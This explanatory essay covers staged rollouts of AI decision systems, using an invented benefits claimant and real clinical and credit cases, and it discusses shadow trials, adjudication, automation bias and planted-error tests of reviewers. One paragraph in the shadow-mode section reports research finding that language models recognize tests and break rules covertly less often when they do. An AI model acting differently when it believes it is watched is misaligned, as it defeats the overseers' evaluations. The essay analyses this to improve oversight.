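# Staged autonomy rollouts where errors are costly and hard to observe

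## What is a staged rollout, and when are errors hard to observe?

A staged rollout puts an AI system to work in steps. The system first runs on real cases without affecting them, then acts with a person's approval, and later acts alone while people check its decisions afterwards. An autonomy step is any change that lets the system's decisions take effect with less human checking or on a wider range of cases. These are usually decisions that staff already make in large numbers, such as renewing a prescription, granting a loan or paying a benefit.

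A staged rollout only helps if people discover the mistakes of one stage before the next one starts. Often they do. When a navigation app sends drivers down a closed road, they notice at once, and some of them complain. But when a sick person wrongly loses a benefit, neither that person nor the agency may ever learn that the decision was a mistake. Six months without complaints then don't show whether the system is good or bad.

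### The stages, and who can stop a wrong decision

In an invented case, Joan, a cleaner with a bad back, claims a disability benefit that is open only to people below a certain monthly income. Her employer has just paid her eight months of back pay in a lump sum. The agency should pay her the benefit, but its new system counts the lump sum as a single month's wage, which puts her over the limit.

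The usual first stage is an offline test, in which developers run the system on closed files and compare its outputs with what caseworkers decided at the time. If the system refuses Joan's claim, which a caseworker paid long ago, the refusal doesn't affect her and shows up as a mismatch. But live cases can differ from old ones in ways nobody thought to check. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that predicted from ultrasound images which infants' swollen kidneys would need surgery. It did well on past scans but no better than chance on new patients.

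The next stage is shadow mode, in which the system receives live claims but its outputs affect nothing. Joan's caseworker reads the payslip, asks about the lump sum and pays her, while the system's refusal is recorded in a log that the caseworker cannot see. The system's error cannot affect Joan at this stage because the existing process, with whatever faults it already has, still decides her claim.

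Under prior approval, a person must approve each output before it takes effect. Joan's file now reaches the caseworker with a proposed refusal and a reason, "income above limit". The caseworker may be the only person who can stop the error, but has to open the payslip to catch it. People tend to accept machine output they should reject (automation bias), so the caseworker may approve the refusal without checking it.

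With after-the-fact review, the refusal letter goes out at once. A caseworker still checks every decision, perhaps a week later, and can reverse the refusal, but by then the agency can only repair the harm, not prevent it. If Joan's rent fell due in between, the reversal comes too late to help her pay it on time.

The last stage is sampled audit, in which people check only some of the decisions, chosen at random or by risk. Suppose the agency decides 10,000 claims a month and wrongly refuses 100 of them. A random 5% audit can estimate the error rate quite well, but it will find only about five of the wrong refusals. The other 95 will stand unless the claimants object.

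A pilot in Utah closely follows the later part of this sequence. Doctronic, a health technology company, runs an AI system there that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) starts with prior approval, in which a physician reviews each renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards, and from then on they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

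The pilot also has a safeguard that Joan lacks. A pharmacist who doubts a renewal can send it to a physician before the patient gets the drug, even after prior approval has ended. This safeguard covers only approvals, because a renewal that the system turns down never reaches a pharmacist. If the system cannot match a patient to a prescription, the agreement requires it to turn the patient away and give them a technical support address. Patients can get a physician at any point, but only if they ask for one.

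*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026), a paper on AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets out six stages instead of these five. One of the six is a randomized trial comparing AI-assisted prescribing with ordinary prescribing. Such a trial measures whether patients do better, rather than relying on a reviewer's judgment of whether a decision looks right.

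### Less checking and wider scope

The first kind of autonomy step reduces the checking on the same cases, for example by replacing prior approval with after-the-fact review. The second kind keeps the same checking but widens the range of cases. If Joan's agency starts with claimants who have one employer and then adds the self-employed, it has taken an autonomy step even if caseworkers still approve every decision. This kind is easier to take without noticing, because nobody has to remove a safeguard.

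The two interact, since a good record on one kind of case is weak evidence about another. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the original terms of Doctronic's pilot ended prior approval after 250 prescriptions in total. Under the revised terms, each group of medications must reach 250 separately, and the office must still agree to the move. Scope can also shrink, as it did when the office removed butalbital and flecainide from the list of permitted drugs.

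Published scales of autonomy often reduce oversight and widen the system's tasks in the same step. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) mostly avoids this. Its system first flags problems, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally acts directly, but only in clearly defined uses. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels, and the top one combines minimal oversight with a whole workflow, from checking the quality of a scan to diagnosis and scheduling the follow-up. If a hospital moved straight to that level and then saw more errors, it would struggle to tell whether the reduced oversight or the wider range of tasks had caused them.

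### Where the practice comes from

Lenders have tested new decision rules on live customers for decades. FICO, a credit-scoring company, dates its product for this, TRIAD, to the mid-1980s in *The Benefits of Champion/Challenger Testing in Decision Management*. The existing strategy is called the champion, and the alternative the challenger. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a manual chapter for US bank examiners, explains that a bank can try the challenger on a portion of its accounts and keep the champion on the rest. Unlike a system in shadow mode, the challenger makes decisions that take effect for some customers, so the bank sees how those decisions turn out.

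Software engineers run a new version of a program in shadow mode by copying live traffic to it and discarding its responses. A US field test in 2009 and 2010 used an early form of this for driver assistance. *Safety Impact of an Integrated Crash Warning System*, by Nodine, Lam and colleagues, reports that 108 drivers each used a car with a crash-warning system for about 40 days. For roughly the first 12 days, the car recorded all alerts without issuing them to the driver. Tesla was using the name "shadow mode" by October 2016, when Chapman (2016) reported in *Tesla to build self-driving tech into all cars* that the company would log when its software might have avoided or caused accidents had it been in control, according to Tesla. In a later letter, quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International, Tesla described features that run in the background "without actuating vehicle controls".

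Medical researchers call the same thing a silent trial, among other names. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) lists "silent evaluation", "shadow trial" and "shadow evaluation" as synonyms. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025, with wide variation in what researchers called them and why they ran them. Silent trials can also have an administrative advantage. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), the researchers hid the system's outputs from radiologists, so hospital governance teams could approve the work as a service evaluation.

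### Two kinds of error, and something to compare them with

A false positive is a case that a system flags but should not have, and a false negative is one that it should have flagged but didn't. Wrongly refusing Joan's claim is a false negative if the system looks for eligible claimants, but a false positive if it looks for ineligible ones. The terms "wrongful refusal" and "wrongful approval" avoid this ambiguity.

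A single score can hide one kind of error behind the other. In its first silent trial, the kidney model that Kwong and colleagues tested missed none of the 136 obstructed kidneys because it flagged all 523 kidneys in the trial, including the 387 without an obstruction. The team had deliberately set the threshold to favour catching obstructions, because a missed one would do particular harm. That choice was reasonable, but the number of missed obstructions alone is not enough to judge the model.

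Error counts also need a comparator, which is usually the existing process. Suppose 7,000 of the agency's 10,000 monthly claims are valid. The system wrongly refuses 140 of those and wrongly approves 90 of the other 3,000, for a total of 230 errors. Caseworkers given the same claims would wrongly refuse 70 and wrongly approve 210, for a total of 280. The system makes fewer errors than the caseworkers but turns away twice as many people who qualify. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse it is to refuse Joan than to pay someone who does not qualify, which accuracy figures don't measure.

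The caseworker's decision, used as the comparator, can also be wrong. When the system and caseworker disagree, either or both may be wrong, and when they agree, they may share a mistake. Detecting these errors requires adjudication, an independent judgment of what the right decision was. Doctronic's proposal, which forms part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy agreement, cites a study of 500 telehealth visits in which the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Experts who reviewed the mismatches preferred the system's performance in 36.1% of them. The company has an obvious interest in that figure, but counting every disagreement as a machine error would still have been wrong.

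### Why an error stays hidden

Sometimes errors are hard to observe because the outcome comes late, a problem that waiting can solve. According to the FDIC, FICO credit scores rank people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on payments in the 24 months after scoring. A lender that relaxed its checks after three months without problems would have seen only an eighth of that period. According to FICO's *Adaptive Control*, the full effect of a credit decision may take months or years to appear.

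Waiting does not help when the decision itself prevents the outcome that would show whether it was right. An applicant who is refused a loan can neither repay it nor default on it, so the lender has outcomes only for the people it approved. Statisticians call this gap selective labels. The lender also gets no repayment record when a loan officer refuses credit to someone who scored above the cut-off (a "high-side override" in the FDIC's *Glossary*), so it can never check whether the officer or the score was right. The gap can be harder to notice in medical data. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child eventually had surgery to relieve it, so a child whom surgeons wrongly left alone would be recorded as a correct "not obstructed".

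A third difficulty is that an outcome may arrive on time but not show whether the decision was wrong, because it has many possible causes. Suppose an elderly patient falls two weeks after her prescription is renewed. The cause might be dizziness from the drug, her heart condition, or a loose rug. Evaluators often respond by measuring something closer to the decision. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends that silent trials use a nearer outcome that correlates with the one of interest. But the correlation may be weak, so a system can do well on the substitute and badly on the outcome of interest.

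Finally, the person harmed may not know, or may be unable to say so. Joan's letter gives a reason that sounds right, and she cannot see how the system read her payslip. Utah requires Doctronic to tell users, before they start, how to complain, which helps. The company must also report any adverse health outcome from a renewal, but only if it "becomes aware" of it. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. That was some reassurance, because practitioners were still authorizing every prescription. The same statement would be much less reassuring at the sampled-audit stage, when far fewer people would be checking.

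The table sets out how these four problems fall on typical decisions in each setting.

| | Clinical care: renewing a prescription | Credit: deciding a loan application | Public services: deciding a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approval | The patient keeps taking a drug that has begun to damage her kidneys | The borrower takes on a debt he cannot repay | The agency pays someone who does not qualify |
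| Wrongful refusal | The patient runs out of a drug she needs | The lender turns away someone who would have repaid | The agency turns away someone who qualifies |
| Outcome comes late | Damage can build up for months before a blood test shows it | Default may come a year or two after approval | An overpayment may surface only at the next review; arrears after a refusal build up slowly |
| Decision prevents the outcome | Nobody learns how the patient would have fared on a refused drug | A refused applicant has no repayment record on that loan | A refused claimant never enters the later checks that the agency runs on people it pays |
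| Many possible causes | Age, illness or another drug can produce the same symptom | Job loss can sink a sound loan | Eviction may follow from the refusal or from the troubles behind the claim |
| Person does not know or cannot speak | She may take a side effect for her illness, or be too ill to report it | He rarely learns how the lender treated similar applicants | She may believe the letter, or lack the health or language to appeal |

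Wrongful refusals are generally harder to see than wrongful approvals, and credit is the clearest example. Losses from bad loans appear in a lender's accounts, but nobody records the profit it missed by refusing good ones. The FDIC manual's example of a faulty model makes the more visible error of rating risky applicants as safe, which leaves the bank with the losses. An institution that learns only from its visible mistakes will therefore tend to become stricter, even if it is already too strict.

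Public services can check their refusals more easily than lenders can. If Joan is refused a loan, nobody can know whether she would have repaid it. But whether she qualified for a benefit depends on rules and facts, and a careful person with her payslip could work it out the same afternoon. The agency therefore doesn't need to wait for an outcome or a complaint to find errors, though it does have to pay someone to reread refused claims.

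## What can a shadow phase show?

Shadow mode lets Joan's agency compare the system's decisions with its caseworkers' decisions on the same live claims. How much the agency learns depends on how it sets up the comparison. Most published experience with shadow mode comes from silent trials in hospitals.

### Setting up a silent trial

The system has to work only from the information it would have at the moment of decision. Closed files are misleading because people keep adding to them. If Joan's employer explained the lump sum in a letter that arrived three weeks after her claim, a system tested on the closed file would have the letter, but a live system wouldn't. *STEP* (Campanella, Croken and colleagues, 2026) describes software for running silent trials in pathology laboratories, and lists this difference among the reasons why good results on old data may not carry over. The software also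 records whether the model ran on each case and how long the result took, which matters because a correct prediction is no use if it arrives after the doctor has decided.

Live data can differ in duller ways too. When the kidney model failed on new patients, Kwong and colleagues suspected, among other things, the patients themselves, who were younger than those in the training data and more often had the obstruction on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney barely helped. The main culprit was the image format: the team had trained the model on JPEG files, and the new scans were PNG files. Saving the new scans as JPEGs raised the model's AUC from 0.50 to 0.84. (AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that the model scores a random obstructed kidney above a random unobstructed one, so 0.50 is guessing.)

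A shadow phase can reveal a drop in performance that has no single fault to fix. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system that searches cancer patients' notes for side effects of immunotherapy. Its F1 score, which falls when a system misses real events or raises false alarms, was 0.92 on 263 older notes but 0.72 to 0.79 on 884 new ones during three months of silent use. The researchers attributed the drop to a wider mix of patients, new note templates and changes in how clinicians write.

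Staff must not see the outputs. In the kidney trial, clinicians treated the children as usual while a separate research team recorded the predictions. If Joan's caseworker could see the proposed refusal, they might adopt it, and the agency would be comparing the system partly with itself.

The team also has to freeze the system, because a score that combines results from two versions doesn't measure how well either one performs. An AI agent carries out a task in several steps and may use other software along the way, so the team has to freeze more than the model. *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* advises hospitals to consider revalidating an agent after any change to its prompts, knowledge sources or permissions. Kwong and colleagues retrained their model with the data from the first silent trial and rightly ran a second trial on new patients, where the AUC was above 0.90. Without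 that second trial, their best evidence would have come from the same scans they had used to find the fault.

Many systems produce a score, and a team must choose the cut-off that turns it into a decision. If the team picks the cut-off that works best on the trial's own cases, the results will look better than they should. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, avoided this by setting two cut-offs on earlier samples. Their model, EAGLE, predicts from a microscope slide whether a lung tumour has a mutation in the EGFR gene. Patients with the mutation need different drugs. Full genetic sequencing takes weeks, so the hospital also runs a rapid test, which uses up some of the small tissue sample. EAGLE scores below the lower cut-off count as negative, those above the upper one count as positive, and cases in between go to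 the rapid test.

The team then ran EAGLE silently for four months and analysed 197 samples. The strictest pair of cut-offs would have avoided 18% of the rapid tests, down from 25% on the earlier samples. The loosest pair would have avoided 43%, the same as before. This comparison was possible only because the team had chosen its cut-offs before seeing the 197 results.

Someone must then determine the right answer in each case. EAGLE's team had unusually good reference answers, because the hospital sequenced every tumour in the trial regardless of what EAGLE or the rapid test had found. A system that predicts an event can also be scored against what happens. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model that ran silently for six months and predicted how long each of 1,052 admissions would last. Each prediction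 could be checked once the child went home. Most decisions can't be checked in either way, so people have to judge what the right answer was, which takes time. In the immunotherapy trial, two people labelled the first 102 notes and agreed closely, and one research assistant labelled the other 782 alone.

An overall score can also hide a group for which the system works badly. Kwong and colleagues broke their results down by sex, side of the kidney, ultrasound machine and postal code. The repaired model caught more than 90% of the obstructions in every group, but its rate of false alarms varied a lot. EAGLE's AUC was 0.90 on samples from the original lung tumour but only 0.75 on samples from where the cancer had spread, so the team limited its plans for clinical use to samples from the original tumour. This is a sensible way to use subgroup results to decide where a system should not yet act.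 Some gaps appear only when a system is tested at another site. *Ancestry-Associated Performance Variability of Open-Source AI Models for EGFR Prediction* retested EAGLE at another cancer centre and found an AUC of 0.83. As its title indicates, the performance of such models varied with patients' ancestry.

Finally, the team needs to write down in advance what result would end the shadow phase, because a team under pressure to launch can nearly always find some figure that looks good enough. *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge* proposes a silent run for a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The hospital would consider switching it on only after reviews, specified beforehand, of its technical performance, fairness, effect on nurses' workload and whether its predicted risks match the real ones. Joan's agency might require that the system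 refuse no more valid claims than caseworkers do, both overall and among people with irregular pay.

### What published trials have measured

Many silent trials do much less than this. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* (Nature Health, 2026) started from 891 articles and kept 75. The great majority reported technical metrics such as AUC. Far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true of the patients, and how thoroughly they did so varied widely. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials used metrics with no clinical use and others looked at "the bare minimum".

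The missing checks matter more than the choice of metric. A hospital can calculate an AUC from data already in its records, such as the treating doctor's diagnosis, but a good score may then mean only that the model agrees with the doctor.

The review is part of the groundwork for CANAIRI, the Collaboration for Translational AI Trials. Melissa McCradden, who also worked on the kidney trial, leads the international project from the Australian Institute for Machine Learning (AIML) in Adelaide. No formal guidelines for silent trials exist, and the group aims to write them. According to AIML's *Project CANAIRI takes flight* (2025), it plans to study current practice, survey experts to produce practical guidance, and make materials for patients, clinicians and developers.

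The group also wants silent trials to cover more than accuracy. According to AIML's *Project CANAIRI*, a "translational trial" would also look at how people work with the tool, what it costs, and whether it is lawful and acceptable to the public. McCradden and colleagues add local fairness checks and patient involvement.

McCradden calls the silent trial an "algorithm graveyard" and wants to make it mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools. The kidney model is a good argument for doing so. But requiring only a silent trial would achieve little, because a hospital could comply by reporting an AUC. Requiring hospitals to check a sample of outputs against the truth would be more useful, though more expensive.

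### A month of tumour boards in Heidelberg

*Clinical decision support in hematological malignancies using a case-grounded AI agent* (Zoller, Kalz and colleagues, 2026) reports a silent trial of HemaGuide, an AI agent that recommends treatments for blood cancers. At Heidelberg University Hospital, a meeting of specialists called a tumour board makes these treatment decisions. HemaGuide reads the documents that doctors prepare for the board. It follows a treatment guideline for routine cases, and for harder ones it also looks up similar past cases and published research.

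For one month, the team ran HemaGuide on the board's cases the day before each meeting, and the board decided without seeing its recommendations. Two haematologists then independently compared each recommendation with the board's decision, and a third settled any disagreement between them. They gave up to four points for the choice of drugs, two for the aim of the treatment, and four for fitting the dose and risks to the patient. HemaGuide scored at least eight of the ten points, which counted as agreement with the board, in 53 of 64 cases (82.8%).

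The blinding was sound, and the result is close to the 81.8% that HemaGuide scored on 555 past cases from a hospital in Munich. Still, 82.8% is less solid than it looks. The board discussed 92 cases that month, and the team left out 28 of them. It excluded cases with too little diagnostic information, cases that mainly involved showing scans, and cases where the board's recommendation simply followed from enrolling the patient in a clinical trial. A live system would receive the incomplete files too, and might do worst on them. The scoring was also fairly lenient, since a recommendation could lose half its points for the choice of drugs and still count as agreement. And with only 64 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 72% to 90%. (How many cases a step needs is the subject of a later section.)

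The bigger difficulty is that HemaGuide was graded against the board's own decisions. It draws on more than 2,000 earlier cases from the same hospital's boards, so it may have picked up their bad habits, and any recommendation that repeated one would count as a success. The Munich result suggests that HemaGuide learned more than local custom, but two German university hospitals could easily share some customs. Grading this way can also count a good recommendation as a failure. In about four of the 11 cases without agreement, HemaGuide proposed a different treatment that still fitted the guidelines. The share of good recommendations could therefore be higher or lower than 82.8%. The researchers acknowledge that boards differ and call for independent outside experts to adjudicate future trials.

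### Why agreement is not correctness

Suppose Joan's agency runs its system in shadow mode on 1,000 claims. The system and the caseworkers agree on 920 and differ on 80. Adjudication is expensive, so the agency sends only the 80 to an independent expert, who finds that the system was wrong on 30 and the caseworkers on 50. This suggests error rates of 3% and 5% across the 1,000 claims.

These rates assume that every agreed decision was correct. But a hurried caseworker might make the same mistake as the system and count Joan's lump sum as a month's wage. If the system and the caseworkers made the same mistake in 40 of the 920 agreed claims, the system would have 70 errors and the caseworkers 90, so the true error rates would be 7% and 9%.

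The system still comes out ahead by the same two percentage points, because shared mistakes raise both error rates equally. If, out of *n* cases, the system alone is wrong in *s*, the human alone in *h*, and both in *b*, then the system's error rate is (*s* + *b*)/*n* and the human's is (*h* + *b*)/*n*. The human's rate minus the system's is (*h* − *s*)/*n*, which doesn't depend on *b*. Adjudicating the disagreements is therefore enough if the agency only wants to know which of the two makes fewer mistakes.

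It is not enough if the agency wants to know whether the system can safely run unsupervised. At 10,000 claims a month, an error rate of 3% means 300 wrong decisions and a rate of 7% means 700. The 40 shared mistakes are also the ones prior approval is least likely to catch, since the caseworkers made them on their own.

Medical laboratories face this problem because they often have to compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. Some run a third test only on the samples where the two differ, but *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review, notes that experts typically advise against this method because it produces biased estimates. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* recommends the word "agreement" over terms like "sensitivity" when there is no reliable standard. By that rule, the HemaGuide team was right to report "concordance" rather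 than accuracy.

The bias gets worse if a team rechecks only one kind of disagreement. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a sepsis alarm that also ran silently in two emergency departments. Two physicians who co-wrote the study reviewed the charts of patients with false alarms for signs that it had been reasonable to suspect a bacterial infection. This is a fair way to find out why an alarm goes off, but rechecking false alarms alone can only lower a system's error count, because nobody is looking for the patients it missed.

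The agency can fix this by having the expert adjudicate some of the agreed cases too. If it draws 200 of the 920 at random, it should expect to find about nine shared mistakes, which is enough to show that 3% is far too low. The expert should not know which claims were agreed, or who decided what. It also helps if the expert comes from outside the agency, since someone who learned the income rules from the same manual may make the same mistakes.

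### What shadow mode cannot show

Even a perfectly adjudicated shadow phase can't show how people react to the system, because the people doing the work don't see its outputs. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 16 Kenyan clinics where clinicians received live advice from a language model while they wrote up their patients. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and found harmful advice in 115 of them. In 67 of those cases, the advice appeared in the clinician's final notes. A shadow phase could have found the harmful advice, but not how often it reached the notes. It also couldn't have shown that clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of the records, even though nearly all of the advice on managing patients followed local guidelines.

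Gallifant and colleagues ran a separate experiment to study such reactions. They randomly assigned 17 research staff to label notes with the system's help first or without it first. With help, the median time per note fell from about seven minutes to four, and staff got more labels right and agreed with one another far more often. But the researchers could not tell how much of the extra agreement came from automation bias.

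Shadow mode also leaves out the effects of acting on a system's predictions. EAGLE's main promise is that fewer rapid tests would leave more tissue for sequencing. The hospital kept running the rapid tests during the silent trial, so no tissue was saved and the trial could not show whether patients would benefit. The researchers say that measuring the benefit would require a trial in which EAGLE's predictions guide treatment. Even when a system's advice reaches patients, its effect on their health can be small or absent. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial in Kenya, found no significant difference in treatment failures.

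For an AI agent the gap is wider, because each step depends on the result of the last one. Suppose the agency's system can write to claimants. In shadow mode it might draft a message asking Joan about the lump sum, but the agency never sends it, so Joan never replies. The agency learns that the system asks sensible questions, but not how it handles the replies.

A shadow phase also can't show the outcomes of decisions that nobody took. In the 11 Heidelberg cases where HemaGuide and the board did not agree, patients received the treatment the board chose, so nobody knows how they would have fared on HemaGuide's choice. *AI as an intervention* recommends a separate method, causal off-policy evaluation, which uses past records to estimate what would have happened under different decisions. This works only if staff sometimes made the choice the system would have made and the records capture their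 reasons. Lenders face a harder version of this problem with the applicants they refuse.

An agent may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that language models often recognized in their written reasoning that they were in a test, and that this awareness made them less likely to break rules covertly. An agent can sometimes recognize a shadow run, for instance because none of its messages ever gets a reply. Good behaviour in shadow mode is therefore weaker evidence for an agent that can notice such signs than for a model like EAGLE, which receives only a slide.

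## What does a clean record under human review show?

Under prior approval, caseworkers at Joan's agency see the system's proposals, so the agency can start to learn how they react. Suppose that after six months only 3 in every 1,000 decisions have done serious harm. A caseworker approved or changed every decision, so that figure describes the system and its reviewers together, and the agency can't tell from it how often the system would do serious harm if it acted alone.

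Let *e* be the system's error rate and *d* the share of its errors that reviewers catch. The rate of harm is *e*(1 − *d*) with review and *e* without it, so removing review multiplies harm by 1/(1 − *d*). If caseworkers catch nine errors in ten, the multiplier is 10, and 3 harms per 1,000 claims become 30. At 10,000 claims a month, that means 300 harmful decisions instead of 30. Later checks would find some of the 300, but only after the letters had gone out.

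The agency can't tell from the record alone which multiplier applies. Three harms per 1,000 could come from a system that errs 6 times per 1,000 with reviewers who catch half of its errors, or from one that errs 300 times per 1,000 with reviewers who catch 99%. The agency can learn less about the system from the record when reviewers catch more of its errors.

Reviewers can also cause harm by overriding correct proposals. If they override a share *r* of these, harm under review becomes *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*r*. Removing reviewers reduces harm when they make more decisions wrong than they correct.

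### What an override log leaves out

The agency may not know about the 3 harms per 1,000, because nobody noticed those errors when they happened, but it has a log of the proposals that caseworkers overrode. If the system errs 30 times per 1,000 and caseworkers catch 27 of those errors, the log contains 27 justified overrides.

The same 27 overrides would also result if the system erred 90 times per 1,000 decisions and caseworkers caught only 30% of its errors. In that case, 63 wrong decisions per 1,000 would go out unnoticed. The log shows only the product *ed*, so counting more overrides can't separate the error rate from the detection rate.

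A falling override rate is just as ambiguous. If it drops from 27 to 9 per 1,000, the system may be making a third as many errors, which would cut harm from 3 to 1. Or the caseworkers may have stopped reading payslips, so that *d* fell from 0.9 to 0.3 and harm rose to 21. A bad system can therefore show few known harms if its reviewers are good, or few overrides if they approve nearly everything. This applies to a physician approving Doctronic's renewals in Utah as well as to Joan's caseworker.

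### Planting errors to test the reviewers

The agency can estimate *d* by planting errors. It takes claims for which an independent expert has already established the right answer, attaches a wrong proposal to each, and mixes them into the caseworkers' queues. Caseworkers may know that tests happen, but not which claims are tests. Their decisions on test claims should not take effect, or the test would harm people like Joan.

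Suppose caseworkers catch 90 of 100 planted errors and, for every 1,000 ordinary claims, an expert confirms that 27 of their overrides were justified. Dividing 27 by 0.9 gives an error rate of 30 per 1,000, so about 3 errors per 1,000 claims went undetected. The agency can calculate this without complaints or known outcomes, which makes planted errors useful when harm is hard to observe.

The estimate is also fairly precise. With 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for *d* is about 0.83 to 0.94, which puts the system's error rate between about 29 and 33 per 1,000, ignoring chance variation in the 27. If the agency instead multiplied the 3 known harms by 1/(1 − *d*), it would get a range of about 17 to 54 from the same test, because small changes in *d* change that multiplier a lot.

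Planting errors only works if they are about as hard to spot as the real ones. Suppose 20 of the system's 30 errors are glaring, such as a file that belongs to someone else, and 10 are subtle, such as counting Joan's lump sum as a month's wage. Caseworkers catch all of the glaring errors and seven of the subtle ones. If the agency plants only glaring errors, it will conclude that caseworkers miss nothing. The log from shadow mode is a good source of realistic errors, including some that the caseworkers had also made.

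The number of planted errors also matters. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment on DiagnosUs, where people compete to label medical images. Their task was to spot blasts, which are cancerous white blood cells. The platform mixes in images with known answers and tells people how they did on those. When the researchers raised the share of blasts among the known images from 20% to 50%, people missed fewer blasts in the other images, where the share stayed at 20%.

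If Joan's agency plants many errors and tells caseworkers which ones they missed, it may therefore make them more alert than usual. This would help claimants, but the test would overstate *d* for an ordinary week. The simplest solution is to keep planting errors for as long as the agency relies on the review, so that caseworkers always work under the test conditions.

### Why reviewers may catch fewer errors as the system improves

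People miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which students classified cell images. When only 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average, even though they knew how common such cells were.

A majority vote of seven students missed more cancerous cells than a single student did, because if each person will probably miss a cell, most of the group will probably miss it too. Adding a second caseworker to Joan's file might therefore achieve little. Looking for cancer cells is different from checking a machine's proposals, but a benefits system that errs 3% of the time would give its reviewers much less to find than those students had.

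Reviewers may also try less hard. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*) found that people reduced their effort when the AI's prediction was confident. This can be a sensible way to save time if the AI is usually right when confident, but it means that confident mistakes get the least checking.

Suppose an update cuts the system's errors from 30 to 10 per 1,000, and caseworkers relax so that *d* falls from 0.9 to 0.6. Unnoticed errors rise from 3 to 4 per 1,000, even though the system makes a third as many errors. Overrides fall from 27 to 6, which looks like an improvement. The multiplier also falls, from 10 to 2.5, so removing the review would add fewer unnoticed errors than before the update. The agency can't detect these effects with an old estimate of *d*, so it has to repeat the test after each significant change.

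### What people do with wrong advice

Researchers have run what amount to planted-error tests on professionals, mostly in medicine. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomized trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group received error-free recommendations, and the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

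The group with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, and the other group, whose recommendations contained errors in half the cases, did so in 76.1%. The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than these averages suggest. If the second group did as well as the first on its three clean cases, it was right on only about 62% of the flawed ones. Even that figure may overstate how well the physicians caught errors. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of them consulted ChatGPT, so some who got a flawed case right may never have seen the bad advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it compares bad advice with good advice, not with no advice.

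An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion* recounts, found a larger effect among 27 radiologists. They rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Among very experienced readers it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience clearly helped, but reviewers who catch 45.5% of errors prevent less than half of the harm. (The clinicians in the Kenyan clinics kept a similar share of the harmful advice out of their notes.)

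The popular remedy of giving reasons for a proposal has poor evidence behind it. *From model failure to system harm* cites a randomized study of 457 clinicians in which a systematically biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the drop. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies and found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust in wrong recommendations as well as right ones. The note "income above limit" on Joan's file could easily have the same effect on a reviewer.

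*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to Joan's case. The researchers recruited 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits that help people apply for food stamps and other programmes. Each caseworker answered 45 hard multiple-choice questions about the rules, either alone or with suggestions from a simulated chatbot. The researchers set the chatbot's accuracy at ten levels from 53% to 100%.

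On the 35 questions for which some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion, caseworkers who saw no suggestion were right 38% of the time. Accuracy rose to 72.9% with a correct suggestion and fell to 18.5% with a wrong one. Wrong suggestions did the most harm on easy questions, where they cut accuracy by about two-thirds, so caseworkers were giving up answers they would have got right by themselves.

They also couldn't tell a good chatbot from a bad one. The correlation between its perceived and actual accuracy was only 0.04, and they did not agree with it noticeably more often when it was better. An agency that asks its caseworkers whether the system is reliable would therefore learn very little. Participants' confidence did not follow the AI's accuracy in *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* either. They were right 62.5% of the time when the AI suggested the correct diagnosis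 and 40.0% when it did not.

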